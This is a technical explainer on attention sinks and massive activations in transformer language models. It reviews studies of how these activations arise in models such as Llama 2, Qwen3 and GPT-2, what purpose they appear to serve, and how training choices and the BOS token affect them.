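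Sun, Chen and colleagues published only the magnitudes before normalization, so the normalized values are calculated from those and ignore the activations' signs. They also didn't report which token has which value. Llama 2 7B has four massive activations when the text contains a full stop or newline and only two when it contains neither. The four form two pairs with the same ratio. The smaller pair therefore probably belongs to the delimiter token. The calculation also omits the fifth-largest value, 156.9. If that value belongs to the delimiter token too, the token's normalized pair becomes 54.2 and 32.3.

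The learned gain then multiplies the two coordinates by two numbers that are the same for every token, so the tokens stay alike. Shi and colleagues point out that a gain can change a vector's direction, but that here it mostly amplifies coordinates that already dominate.

Once two values make up nearly all of the vector's length, further growth in them hardly changes the normalized vector. If both grew tenfold, the first token's normalized pair would still be 55.1 and 32.5, and the ordinary value would fall from 0.004 to 0.0004. In the models Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained, removing weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275, but the sink ratio fell from 46.0% to 33.8%.

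### How alike the tokens become

Sun, Canziani and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare the vectors of massive-activation tokens in Llama 2 7B. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The vectors pointed in various directions before the step-up block but in nearly the same direction after it, with similarities close to 1.

Sun, Chen and colleagues give an example in which the word "Who" and a newline have almost identical vectors after normalization. They found the same effect in Microsoft's Phi-2, which uses the older LayerNorm. LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, but a few huge values still dominate its scaling factor. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) reports similar behaviour in a speech recognition system built on Llama. In that system,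 later sink tokens have massive activations in the same dimensions as the BOS token, and their hidden states point in nearly the same direction as its hidden state.

Shi and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B inputs from several different tasks. After the layer that creates the massive activation, the first token's hidden state had nearly the same direction for all of them, and it kept that direction through the middle layers. This would be less surprising in a model that adds a BOS token, because the first token would be the same in every text. Qwen3-4B doesn't add one, so its first token changes with the input.

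Tokens with massive activations also become less like other tokens. In Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, *OrthoRank* (2025) found that the similarity between the sink token and ordinary tokens drops sharply after the layer where the sink forms. The similarity tends to rise again in later layers, as the ordinary tokens slowly turn toward the sink token.

### From a constant input to a constant key

Each head multiplies the normalized vector by its own matrix W_K to get a key. Column j of W_K is what coordinate j contributes to the key. An ordinary token's key mixes contributions from thousands of columns, but for a massive-activation token in Llama 2 7B only two of them matter. Call these columns a and b. The larger massive activation is positive on average and the smaller one negative, so, leaving out the gain,

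k ≈ 55a − 33b

All such keys lie in the plane spanned by a and b. Because the ratio of 55 to 33 hardly changes from key to key, the keys are also nearly identical. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the keys of massive-activation tokens typically occupy only one or two dimensions, out of 128 per head in Llama 2 7B.

This derivation leaves out the rotation that Llama models apply to queries and keys according to their position. Two massive-activation tokens at different positions have the same key only before that rotation. But the rotation turns some pairs of coordinates much more slowly than others. By the standard formula, which Gu and colleagues give, the fastest pair in a 128-dimensional head turns by 57° per token, while the slowest turns by only 27° over 4,096 tokens. A query and a sink key that match mainly in the slow pairs therefore still match when they are thousands of tokens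 apart.

Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key in Llama 3 8B is much shorter than the other tokens' keys are on average, even though its hidden state is huge. They saw the same in Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, GPT-2 and Pythia. Since RMSNorm gives every vector the same length, W_K and the gain together must shrink the massive-activation direction more than most others.

To see why such a short key still gets so much attention, Gu and colleagues split the dot product behind each logit into lengths and an angle:

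q · k = ‖q‖ ‖k‖ cos(q, k)

For the first token, the product of the lengths was relatively small but the cosine was large. The measurements were taken after the rotation, so the alignment survives it. *SinkRouter* (2026) also found that BOS keys are shorter than other keys and form a compact, separate cluster, and likewise concluded that direction matters more than length.

A sink token can get most of the attention even if its key is short, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a query in a 128-dimensional head has length 15. A sink key of length 3 whose cosine with the query is 0.5 gets a logit of 15 · 3 · 0.5 / √128 ≈ 2. An ordinary key of length 10 with a cosine of −0.3 gets about −4. With these logits, as in the earlier softmax example, a sink competing with 100 ordinary tokens gets about 80% of the attention.

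### Why some heads have a sink and others don't

Each head learns its own query and key matrices in training, and these determine the angle between its queries and the sink key. Sun, Canziani and colleagues report that in a sink head, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to the fixed sink key than to the ordinary keys. The sink then gets the highest logit for almost any text. In other heads, the queries lie closer to the ordinary keys, and attention depends on what the tokens mean.

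Their evidence for this step is weaker than for the earlier ones. They show one typical sink head and one other head using t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional points in two dimensions. t-SNE keeps close neighbours together but distorts longer distances, and a logit depends on angles and lengths rather than distance. Gu and colleagues' cosines are more direct evidence, at least for sink heads.

In a blog post, Larry Dial examined the directions of queries and keys in the smallest GPT-2 model, whose largest massive activation is in dimension 447 of the first token. That dimension contributes a fixed direction to the keys of each head. From layer 4 on, the queries had a positive dot product with this direction in nearly every head and at nearly every position. The keys of later tokens almost always had a negative dot product with it. Ordinary queries therefore lie on the same side as the sink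 key, opposite the ordinary keys. This would also explain why Sun, Chen and colleagues found mostly negative logits between ordinary tokens in Llama 2 7B.

The queries of very different words all point roughly the same way, which is possible because the hidden states of ordinary tokens in GPT-2 also have a lot in common. Dial found cosine similarities above 0.5 between these hidden states, whereas two random vectors with 768 coordinates would typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero. A head can turn the shared part into a fixed query direction and use the rest to respond to the particular token.

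An experiment by Gu and colleagues suggests that queries learn to point toward the sink key. They trained Llama-style models with about 60 million parameters and gave each head an extra learned key that belonged to no token. In some models, training could change only a few of this key's coordinates, and the others stayed at zero. A key with one adjustable coordinate can only move along a fixed line, so any alignment has to come mostly from changes in the queries. In that setting, 32.2% of heads still had a sink on the extra key, while only 4.7% had one on the first token. The share with a sink on the extra key was no higher with 8 adjustable coordinates and fell to 23.3% with 16, but reached 69.2% with 64.

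### The logits before and after layer 2

In Llama 2 7B, massive activations first appear in the output of layer 2, so layer 3 has the first attention block that can receive them as input. Sun, Chen and colleagues gave the model a prompt that introduces multiple-choice questions about machine learning, and averaged the attention logits over all heads in each layer. The logits changed sharply at layer 3. From that layer on, they showed the split between slightly positive and negative values described earlier, and attention concentrated on the two tokens with massive activations. The paper shows the logits as heat maps without giving numbers, so the exact size of the gap is unclear.

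In Llama 2 70B, massive activations form in layer 9. For a copyright notice dated 2024, they appeared at the first token and at a "2", and both tokens received high attention logits in layers 10, 40 and 60. A digit in a date has little in common with the start of a text, so the massive activations are a more plausible reason for this attention than the tokens' meaning.

In Qwen3-4B, Shi and colleagues found strong sinks in layer 8, right after the feed-forward block of layer 7 creates the massive activation. But they also saw a sink in layer 7's attention block, which runs before that feed-forward block, so the massive activation can't have caused that sink. They suggest that the first token's direction had already become fixed by the time the attention block ran. Some models also have sinks without any massive activations.

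### Changing the activation or the key

The order of the layers shows only that massive activations and sinks occur together. Dial tested the connection in GPT-2 by scaling the normalized massive activation up and down in steps of 0.1 and measuring how attention to the first token changed. Before this scaling, normalization had divided the original value of about 3,000 by roughly 100, which left it near the model's limit of √768 ≈ 27.7.

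In layers 4 to 11, scaling the value up increased attention to the first token for 99.9% of heads and positions, and scaling it down had the opposite effect. Dial also saw more attention to the BOS token after scaling up the largest value in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2. The change had to come after normalization, which would otherwise have cancelled most of it. The experiment used one short prompt and small changes, so it shows the direction of the effect but not how much of the sink depends on the massive activation.

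Shi and colleagues made a larger change in Qwen3-4B. They took the first token's attention input and set the coordinates with the largest gains to zero. This made the sink much weaker but didn't remove it.

*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment that changed the keys themselves, in models that take several kinds of input, such as text, images and sound. Setting only the largest coordinate of each sink key to zero substantially reduced attention to the sinks across layers, even though these keys are already very short vectors.

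*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) created new sinks in vision-language models, which process an image as a series of tokens next to the text. Some image tokens in these models are natural sinks. After subtracting the average image key, the study found that the keys of these natural sinks point the same way as the key of the text's sink. In models with full attention, the median cosine similarity between their keys and the text sink's key was between 0.95 and 1.00, while for other image tokens it was close to 0.

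The study then replaced the keys of eight random image tokens with the key of the text's sink, using 20 images and four models. Those eight tokens received 91% to 97% of the attention within the image, compared with at most 9% when they were given a random key of the same length. The key's direction was therefore enough to turn an ordinary token into a sink, whatever the token represented. This is the strongest evidence for the role of the key's direction, although it comes from attention within images rather than plain text.

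### Larger heads have more sinks

If sinks depend on keeping the sink key separate from ordinary keys, a head needs enough dimensions to separate them. Two random directions typically have a cosine of about ±0.35 in 8 dimensions and ±0.09 in 128. In a small head, many ordinary keys will point partly along the sink key, so queries that match the sink key will partly match them too. A larger head has room for a separate sink direction as well as keys that distinguish between words.

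Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested this by training Llama-style models with different head dimensions. In one series, every model had 32 heads per layer. In another, the number of heads times the head dimension was always 4,096, so models with larger heads had fewer heads.

| Head dimension | Sink ratio, 32 heads | Perplexity | Largest activation | Sink ratio, fixed total | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
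| 8 | 4.1% | 11.3 | 291 | 11.0% | 10.7 |
| 16 | 9.8% | 10.8 | 315 | 30.8% | 10.4 |
| 32 | 27.9% | 10.5 | 829 | 41.1% | 10.3 |
| 64 | 37.7% | 10.3 | 2112 | 44.1% | 10.2 |
| 128 | 46.0% | 10.1 | 3818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| 256 | – | – | – | 52.1% | 10.1 |

With 32 heads, the sink ratio rises from 4.1% to 46.0% as the head dimension grows from 8 to 128. The geometric account predicts this increase, but the first series alone would be weak evidence for it. Its models with larger heads also have more parameters and predict text better, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues found in other experiments that poorly trained models tend to have fewer sinks.

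The second series removes most of this problem, and the sink ratio still rises from 11.0% to 52.1% as head dimension increases. Between dimensions 128 and 256, it rises by six percentage points with no change in perplexity. The number of heads matters less, since going from 8 to 32 heads of dimension 128 raises the ratio only from 37.1% to 46.0%. The model with 8 heads of dimension 128 also has a higher ratio than the one with 32 heads of dimension 32 (37.1% against 27.9%), although both have 1,024 dimensions in total and nearly the same perplexity.

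The massive activations shrink along with the heads, but the smaller heads are the more likely reason the sinks are missing. Even a value of 291 would make up more than 99% of the hidden state's length if the other values were ordinary ones like those in Llama 2 7B. After RMSNorm, the token's vector would be almost as constant as with a value of 3,818.

Gu and colleagues found no such trend in their 60-million-parameter models. They kept the total head dimension at 768 and split it among 8, 4, 2 or 1 heads per layer, which gave sink ratios of 18.2%, 10.7%, 13.0% and 19.5%. They concluded that the number of heads doesn't affect whether sinks emerge. The two results are partly compatible, because Sun, Canziani and colleagues saw most of the increase below 96 dimensions, the size of the smallest heads Gu and colleagues tested. Gu and colleagues' figures are also noisier. With one head per layer,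 their model has only ten heads, so a single head can move the ratio by ten percentage points. The drop between 8 and 4 heads still goes against the trend in the larger models, and neither paper explains it.

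## What the sink does for the model

Sun, Chen and colleagues tested how much Llama 2 depends on its massive activations by overwriting them while the model ran. They changed the values only at the layer where the massive activations first appear, then ran the remaining layers on the altered state. In one version they set the activations to zero, and in another they set each one to its mean over 100 texts.

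| Model | Change | Perplexity, WikiText | Perplexity, C4 | Perplexity, PG-19 (books) | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| Llama 2 7B | Set to zero | infinite | infinite | infinite | 36.75% |
| Llama 2 7B | Set to mean | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
| Llama 2 13B | None | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| Llama 2 13B | Set to zero | 5729 | 5526 | 4759 | 37.50% |
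| Llama 2 13B | Set to mean | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

The accuracy is an average over five tasks, three with two answer choices and two with four, so random guessing would score about 40%. Setting four values to zero in the 7B model, or two in the 13B model, lowers accuracy to that level. Zeroing the same number of median-sized values did no harm, but this is a weak control because it changes 0.2 to 0 rather than 2,622 to 0.

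The values differ slightly between texts, but setting them to their means changes almost nothing. Sun, Chen and colleagues conclude that massive activations work like the bias b in a linear layer y = Wx + b, which doesn't depend on the input. This result is less surprising given normalization, because the two values at a token rise and fall together, so replacing both with their means hardly changes the direction of the vector that the next block receives.

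These models had already learned to rely on massive activations, so the experiment can't show that every model needs them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained some models with few sinks and others with reduced massive activations, and both kinds predict text about as well as the standard design. Ordinary training still tends to produce sinks and massive activations, and researchers have proposed several reasons.

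### A constant part and a scaled-down part

In a head with one sink token, let pᵢ be the share of attention that token i gives to the sink, and vₛ the sink's value vector. Let v̄ᵢ be the average of the other tokens' values, weighted by the attention they receive. The head's output is then

oᵢ = pᵢ vₛ + (1 − pᵢ) v̄ᵢ

Sun, Chen and colleagues made the same split in Llama 2 7B for the prompt "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", where the sinks are "Summer" and the first full stop. The sinks' part of the output was nearly identical for all tokens in the prompt and looked much the same for other prompts. The attention block therefore adds a roughly constant vector to each token's hidden state, although its design contains no such constant.

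The sink also scales down everything the head reads from the rest of the text by the factor 1 − pᵢ, which explains the fivefold difference in the earlier softmax example. Zeroing the massive activations disturbs both effects, so that experiment doesn't show which of them the model needs.

The scaling may well matter more, because the constant is often small. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) found that the BOS token's value vectors in Llama 3.1 8B are much shorter on average than those of other tokens, which they call a value-state drain.

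Rizwan and colleagues contrast two interpretations of the sink from earlier work, as a null position for heads with nothing to read or as a place where the model stores information for later. The storage interpretation is hard to reconcile with causal attention, at least for the first token, which can't attend to anything after it. A later full stop could in principle store a summary of the preceding sentence, but once it has massive activations, RMSNorm shrinks almost to zero the coordinates that could hold such a summary.

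The idea is easier to test in image transformers because they read the whole image at once. Some have extra learned tokens called registers, which their designers thought might collect information about the whole image. Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced all register states at every layer with their averages over 10,000 images. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification test, changed by at most 0.2 percentage points in four model sizes, so these registers evidently act as constants too.

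### An off switch for attention heads

A sink with a very short value vector can serve as the no-op that Clark and colleagues suggested for BERT. A head that gives nearly all its attention to such a sink has an output close to zero, so it adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Guo and colleagues call a head dormant in this state and active when it takes information from the text. They propose that many heads switch between the two states.

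Bigram-Backcopy is a small artificial task for studying attention sinks, in which a model predicts the next character in a sequence. Usually the next character depends only on the current one, with probabilities taken from Shakespeare's text. After "t", "e" or a space, however, the next character is a copy of the one before it, so "he" is followed by another "h". A feed-forward block can handle the usual case, since it needs only the current character, but copying requires attention.

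Guo and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer and one head on this task. The head attended to the preceding character at trigger characters and to the BOS token, which had the shortest value vector, at all others. When they removed the head's output, the model copied worse than random guessing, but its other predictions got no worse, so the head was contributing nothing useful where it attended to the sink.

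They found a similar head in Llama 2 7B, head 25 of layer 16, counting both from 0. It attends mostly to the first token in Wikipedia articles but to later tokens in computer code. Setting its output to zero made the model clearly worse at predicting code but had little effect on its predictions of Wikipedia text. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, describe a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to BOS. In their example, BOS has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe the longest.

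A dormant head can be removed without harm, but removing only its sink does harm because the head then attends to unrelated words. This would explain why zeroing the massive activations ruins Llama 2 even if many of its heads are dormant at any one time.

Guo and colleagues also explain why sinks keep growing in training. A short value vector makes it harmless to attend to the sink, so training raises the sink's attention logit. More attention to the sink makes any remaining content in its value vector more disruptive, so training shortens the vector further. In a simplified version of the task, let α be the sink's logit, with the other logits at zero. For large α, the unwanted contribution from the text shrinks like e⁻ᵅ and the extra loss like its square, so training raises α at a rate proportional to e⁻²ᵅ. The solution is

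α(t) ≈ ½ ln t

where t is training time. Training ten times as long then adds only about 1.15 to the logit, but the logit never stops growing. In OLMo-7B, an open model with published intermediate versions, the sinks in one late layer reached 90% to 100% of the attention early in training, and their value vectors shrank between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Guo and colleagues saw roughly logarithmic growth in the logit there, but count that part of the comparison as inconclusive.

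In the simplified model, training can also stop at a weak sink (low α) whose value vector cancels the unwanted average of the other tokens. Guo and colleagues note that trained models still tend to end up with a large α. One likely reason is that the simplified model assumes every text contains the same number of each character. In real text the average changes, so a fixed value vector can't cancel it.

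### A task that softmax can't solve without a sink

Ran-Milo (2026) proves in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that a sink is unavoidable for one such task. The input is a sequence of L ≥ 4 tokens, each a vector with n ≥ 5 coordinates. Three coordinates mark whether a token is BOS, the trigger or an ordinary token. The rest hold content drawn independently from a continuous distribution with bounded density, except in BOS, where they are zero. One trigger appears at a random position after BOS. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all tokens after BOS, up to and including the trigger. At every other position, it must output the zero vector.

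The theorem concerns a model with a single softmax attention layer. For any ε, δ > 0, there is an error level η > 0 such that every model whose worst-case error is at most η satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Aᵢ₁ ≥ 1 − ε for every non-trigger position i

The permitted error η depends on ε, δ, the length and dimension of the input, and the distribution of the content. As the model approaches a perfect solution, its attention to BOS approaches 100% at positions where it must output zero.

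The proof assumes, for contradiction, that the head gives BOS less than this share at some non-trigger position, however small the error becomes. Some ordinary token then receives a substantial share. By comparing long sequences with shorter ones, Ran-Milo shows that each ordinary token's contribution must be close to zero on its own, rather than merely being cancelled by the others. The value matrix would therefore have to erase the token's content, but it also has to pass that content on when a trigger follows. If two such tokens differ in one content coordinate, and each stands between BOS and the same trigger, the correct averages differ while the model's outputs are nearly the same. The trigger's own contribution lies along a fixed direction, so it can't supply the missing difference.

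The result depends on softmax forcing the attention weights to add up to 1. Ran-Milo also constructs an attention layer that replaces softmax with ReLU, which turns negative scores into zeros and doesn't fix the sum of the weights. This layer solves the task exactly with no attention to BOS. In experiments with sequences of 16 tokens, trained softmax models formed strong sinks and ReLU models formed none.

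The guarantee is much weaker for models with several layers, where at least one layer must have a sink at one or more non-trigger positions. In a trained model with four layers of four heads, some heads had no sink. The theory also leaves out feed-forward blocks, normalization and residual connections, although the multi-layer experiments include residual connections. A head in a language model can still work if its output is merely small, and the theorem doesn't establish how many heads do this kind of task. It does show that a head can't learn to avoid the sink if its output must be close to zero by default but carry detailed content when triggered.

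### Protection against over-mixing

Barbero and colleagues consider the whole network instead of a single head. Attention replaces part of each hidden state with an average over other tokens. Over many layers, this averaging can make the tokens' hidden states too similar to tell apart, and long texts make the problem worse. A head that attends mostly to the sink mixes less of the text into each token.

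To measure mixing, they ask how much a small change to token i at the input can alter token j after L layers. Their upper bound adds up all the paths by which the change can travel:

‖∂hⱼ⁽ᴸ⁾ / ∂hᵢ⁽⁰⁾‖ ≤ Cᴸ · Σ_paths (product of the weights along the path)

C limits how much a single layer can magnify a change. Each step of a path either moves to another token or stays at the same one. The weight of a move is the attention summed over heads, and in a layer with H heads, the residual connection adds 1/H to the weight of staying. If every head moves 80% of its attention from ordinary tokens to the sink, the weights between ordinary tokens fall to a fifth of what they were. A path with three moves between ordinary tokens then contributes 1/125 as much to the bound. The bound leaves out how a change to a token alters the attention shares, and it is only an upper limit on the effect.

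In Gemma 7B, Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect through the layers. The change altered the other tokens' hidden states much more without BOS. When prompts asked for increasingly long sums, the final hidden states also stayed further apart with BOS, and the gap grew with length. Both results fit the theory, but they don't isolate the effect of over-mixing, because removing BOS from a model that has always had it can do a great deal of other damage.

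The theory also predicts more sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. Barbero and colleagues trained models with about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, varying only the context length. Those trained on 128-token contexts had essentially no sinks. Sinks became much more common with longer contexts until the trend levelled off. The loss on held-out text stayed comparable.

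For Llama 3.1, a head counted as having a sink only if BOS received at least 80% of the head's attention on average, instead of the usual 30%.

| Model | Layers | Heads | Heads with a strong sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 46.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78.3% |

The increase across the Llama 3.1 models is large, but the bigger models also predict text better, and better training could account for part of the trend. Sun, Canziani and colleagues raised the sink ratio of a 7B model from 46.0% to 63.3% just by training it on twice as many tokens. Its depth and context length stayed the same, so over-mixing doesn't obviously explain that increase.

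### Sinks and short contexts

Sun, Canziani and colleagues propose that sinks help heads concentrate on nearby text. They observed that, apart from the sink, sink heads attend mostly to tokens close to the query. For a single query, a sink can't change the ratio of attention between near and distant tokens, because it scales both down by the same factor, 1 − p. It can only help by taking a different share of attention for different queries.

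Suppose that 1,000 distant tokens each have a logit of −4 and the sink has a logit of 4. If a nearby token matches the query with a logit of 6, it gets about 85% of the attention, the sink 11% and the distant tokens together 4%. If no nearby token matches, the sink gets 75% and the distant tokens 25%. Without the sink, the distant tokens would then get all the attention. The sink thus works as a gate that depends on the input. Consistent with this, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that giving each head an explicit gate computed from the current hidden state removes most sinks, while a fixed gate doesn't.

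To test the link with short-range prediction, they trained 7B models using the loss from only some positions. If the loss starts at position 1,024, for example, the model is never trained to predict a token from a short context.

| Positions that count | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 12.4 | 42.1% | 5,411 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 10.6 | 46.3% | 4,442 |
| 1 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
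| 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

When training leaves out short contexts, the sink ratio falls from 46.0% to between 1.2% and 13.0%. Leaving out early positions also gives the model fewer predictions to learn from, but that can't be the main reason for the drop. The runs that train on positions 1,024 to 5,120 and 2,048 to 6,144 use about as many positions per text as the standard run, and they reach the same or slightly better perplexity with far fewer sinks.

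Sinks may arise because heads need to favour nearby words, but this is less certain. At the second position of a text, a head that spreads its attention evenly gives half of it to the first token. Training on very short contexts may instead make the first token an easy default, which the model keeps using in longer ones. The ablation doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

The models that learn only from long contexts have the fewest sinks, and most of them predict text as well as the standard model. This is a problem for the strong form of the over-mixing account, in which Barbero and colleagues suggest that sinks may be a necessary side effect of training capable models on long contexts. Extending the maximum context from 256 to 4,096 positions also hardly changes the sink ratio, as long as short contexts remain in the training loss.

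Barbero and colleagues' own context experiment could still be right. Their models were far smaller, were trained on a twentieth as many tokens, and showed almost no sinks at a length of 128, below the range in the table. Barbero and colleagues also found that sinks develop faster with longer contexts, so the difference may shrink with more training.

### Massive activations and the training signal

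RMSNorm discards the length of a hidden state, so it's odd that models learn such enormous values. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, look for the reason in training. After each batch of text, training works backwards through the network to compute gradients, which measure how a small change in each number would affect the loss. When token t gives a share Aₜₛ of its attention to token s, the same share determines how much of t's gradient flows back to the value of s:

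gradient at vₛ = Σₜ≥ₛ Aₜₛ gₜ

where gₜ is the gradient at the head's output for token t. Suppose that 2,048 tokens each give half of their attention to the first one. If their gradients are all equal, the first token's value receives 1,024 times a single gradient, while the other tokens average half of one. Real gradients partly cancel, so the actual difference is smaller.

Chen and colleagues call a token with this concentration a gradient sink. They measured the gradient at the normalized input to attention and compared its value at the first token with the average over the next 31. The median ratio across layers was typically between 10 and 100, both in models they trained and in Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4-9B. Most of the excess came through the value vectors, and some through the keys.

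A massive activation weakens this gradient before it reaches the residual stream. On the way back through RMSNorm, the gradient's length is multiplied by at most

(largest gain) / rms(h)

where rms(h) is the root mean square of the hidden state's coordinates. The Llama 2 7B token with massive activations of 2,622 and 1,547 has a root mean square of about 48, against 0.4 for the ordinary token in the earlier example. The limit is therefore about 120 times lower. Chen and colleagues argue that models learn massive activations because these keep the concentrated gradient from destabilizing training.

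They tested this by training a 0.3-billion-parameter model in which they changed only the backward pass. The model computed the same outputs from the same weights as the standard design, but short value vectors, such as the sink's, received a weaker gradient. Strong sinks still formed, but the massive activations were much smaller. A related version, which also shortened those vectors in the forward pass, reduced the gradient ratio from about 40 to 5.6 and still had sinks.

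The backward-only experiment is good evidence that gradients help create massive activations in these models, but it doesn't explain why sinks form. Chen and colleagues tested only dense Llama-style models and don't rule out other influences, such as the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The optimizer seems to matter. When Guo and colleagues trained three-layer models on the Bigram-Backcopy task with plain gradient descent instead of the common optimizer Adam, the unusually large hidden states disappeared but the sinks remained.

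The models trained without short contexts are harder to fit into this account. In two of the four runs, the largest activation rises to about ten times its usual value, even though these models rarely form sinks, which would suggest less concentrated gradients and smaller massive activations. However, the gradient depends on the total attention that the first token receives, and thousands of small shares can add up without passing the 30% threshold.

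### Two kinds of mixing

*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that sinks limit mixing among the ordinary tokens, while massive activations limit mixing between those tokens and the sink token.

The split of a head's output suggests why both might be useful. Raising p reduces what a token takes in from the ordinary text but increases what it takes in from the sink. If the sink is an ordinary first word, every later token would take in some of that word's meaning. A massive activation prevents most of this by making the sink's normalized hidden state nearly constant. Consistent with this, the paper reports that with massive activations fully suppressed, removing the sink token's value vector could bring the attention sinks back. A sink apparently doesn't need a massive activation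 if it has no content to pass on.

In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano et al. (2026) also connect massive activations with limited mixing, but they focus on how mixing changes with depth. They propose that models mix tokens broadly in the early layers, compress their representations and mix little in the middle layers, and refine individual tokens in the late layers. These stages match the layers where massive activations appear and disappear. They fit less well with Llama 3.1, where Barbero and colleagues found the heads in the middle layers more active than the others.

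Limiting what attention reads can also have a drawback. Shi and colleagues point out that a nearly constant token leaves the attention block with less varied hidden states, and they treat this as a limitation to correct.

### Where the explanations agree and conflict

The off switch, the input-dependent gate and Ran-Milo's theorem are compatible, because in all three a head controls how much it adds by changing the sink's share of attention. A dormant head is then a gate that is almost closed. It also mixes less, so reduced over-mixing could be a further benefit. The accounts differ on what should make sinks more common. If sinks are off switches, a head's sink should appear or disappear depending on the kind of text, as it does in the Llama 2 7B head that is active on code. If models need sinks to limit over-mixing, sinks should be most common when every prediction uses a long context, but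 the context-length ablation found the opposite.

The sink could supply a constant bias and still act as a gate, as long as the head doesn't need the constant. A head that needed it would lose something useful if the sink's value vector became zero, whereas an off switch would work better. In Ran-Milo's task, a perfect solution has no constant at the non-trigger positions. The short value vectors in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 7B also favour the off switch, but some heads may still use the small constant that remains.

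If massive activations mainly serve to stop the sink's content from leaking, as the two-kinds-of-mixing account holds, changing only the gradients shouldn't make them unnecessary. Chen and colleagues' backward-only experiment therefore favours the gradient account, although their model could also have learned to keep the sink's value short without a massive activation. Measuring the gradients in the models trained without short contexts would test the gradient account more directly. If the first token's gradient is no larger than usual in those models, gradient pressure can't explain activations of 38,000 or more.

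## Why the first token is almost always a sink

In a model with causal attention, the first token can attend only to itself. Each head's softmax at that position runs over a single logit, so the attention weight is 100% whatever the query and key are.

Its attention output is therefore easy to calculate. Let x be the token's normalized hidden state. In head h, let V⁽ʰ⁾ be the matrix that turns x into a value, and O⁽ʰ⁾ the matrix that maps the head's output back to the residual stream. The attention block adds

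F(x) = Σₕ O⁽ʰ⁾V⁽ʰ⁾x = Mx

The matrix M is the same for every text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that in the early layers M turns the first token toward the trigger direction, which the step-up block then amplifies. At later positions, each head adds a mixture of values that depends on the text.

It follows that the first token's hidden state depends only on which token it is, at every layer. One can therefore test a model's entire vocabulary by putting each token in first position once. Sun, Canziani and colleagues did this for seven models:

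| Model | Vocabulary | Tokens with massive activations in first position | Share | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 31,887 | 99.65% | 113 |
| Llama 2 13B | 32,000 | 31,889 | 99.65% | 111 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 127,956 | 99.77% | 300 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 152,064 | 149,587 | 98.4% | 2,477 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 152,064 | 149,645 | 98.4% | 2,419 |
| Qwen3 8B | 151,936 | 151,830 | 99.93% | 106 |
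| Qwen3 14B | 151,936 | 151,824 | 99.93% | 112 |

The same tokens rarely had massive activations at later positions. Most of the tokens that don't have them even in first position are rare characters from scripts with little training text. Their embeddings are still close to their initial values, probably because training seldom updated them. So the early layers turn a vector toward the trigger direction only if it resembles the model's learned embeddings.

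### Position or BOS token

The vocabulary test shows that these seven models don't need a BOS token to form a massive activation, but other models do. Whether a model needs one seems to depend on its training. Barbero and colleagues trained models with 120 million parameters on 30 billion tokens. As usual in training, they joined documents together and cut the result into contexts of 2,048 tokens, so a context could begin in the middle of a document. In some runs they put BOS at the start of every context. In others they also stopped tokens from attending to other documents.

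| Start of training contexts | Attention across documents | BOS at test time | Sink ratio | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any token | Yes | No | 65.15% | 2.70 |
| Always BOS | Yes | Yes | 90.84% | 2.69 |
| Always BOS | Yes | No | 0.05% | 7.56 |
| Any token | No | No | 28.23% | 2.67 |
| Any token, but BOS before each document | No | Yes | 83.33% | 2.67 |
| Any token, but BOS before each document | No | No | 50.24% | 2.68 |
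| Always BOS | No | Yes | 90.56% | 2.67 |
| Always BOS | No | No | 0.00% | 7.78 |

If BOS came first in every training context, removing it eliminates the sink and raises the loss to 7.56, a perplexity of about 1,900, compared with 15 with BOS. The other models use whatever token comes first as the sink. The runs with BOS before each document fall in between, presumably because many of their training contexts began partway through a document, so the model also learned to work without BOS at the start.

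Released models differ in the same way. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, removed BOS from four of them. In Llama 3.1 8B, the sink ratio only fell from 93.7% to 89.4%, and from layer 3 on it was 95.4% with or without BOS. Llama 3.2 1B and 3B also recovered by layer 3. But in Mistral 7B v0.3, the ratio fell from 87.5% to 1.9%.

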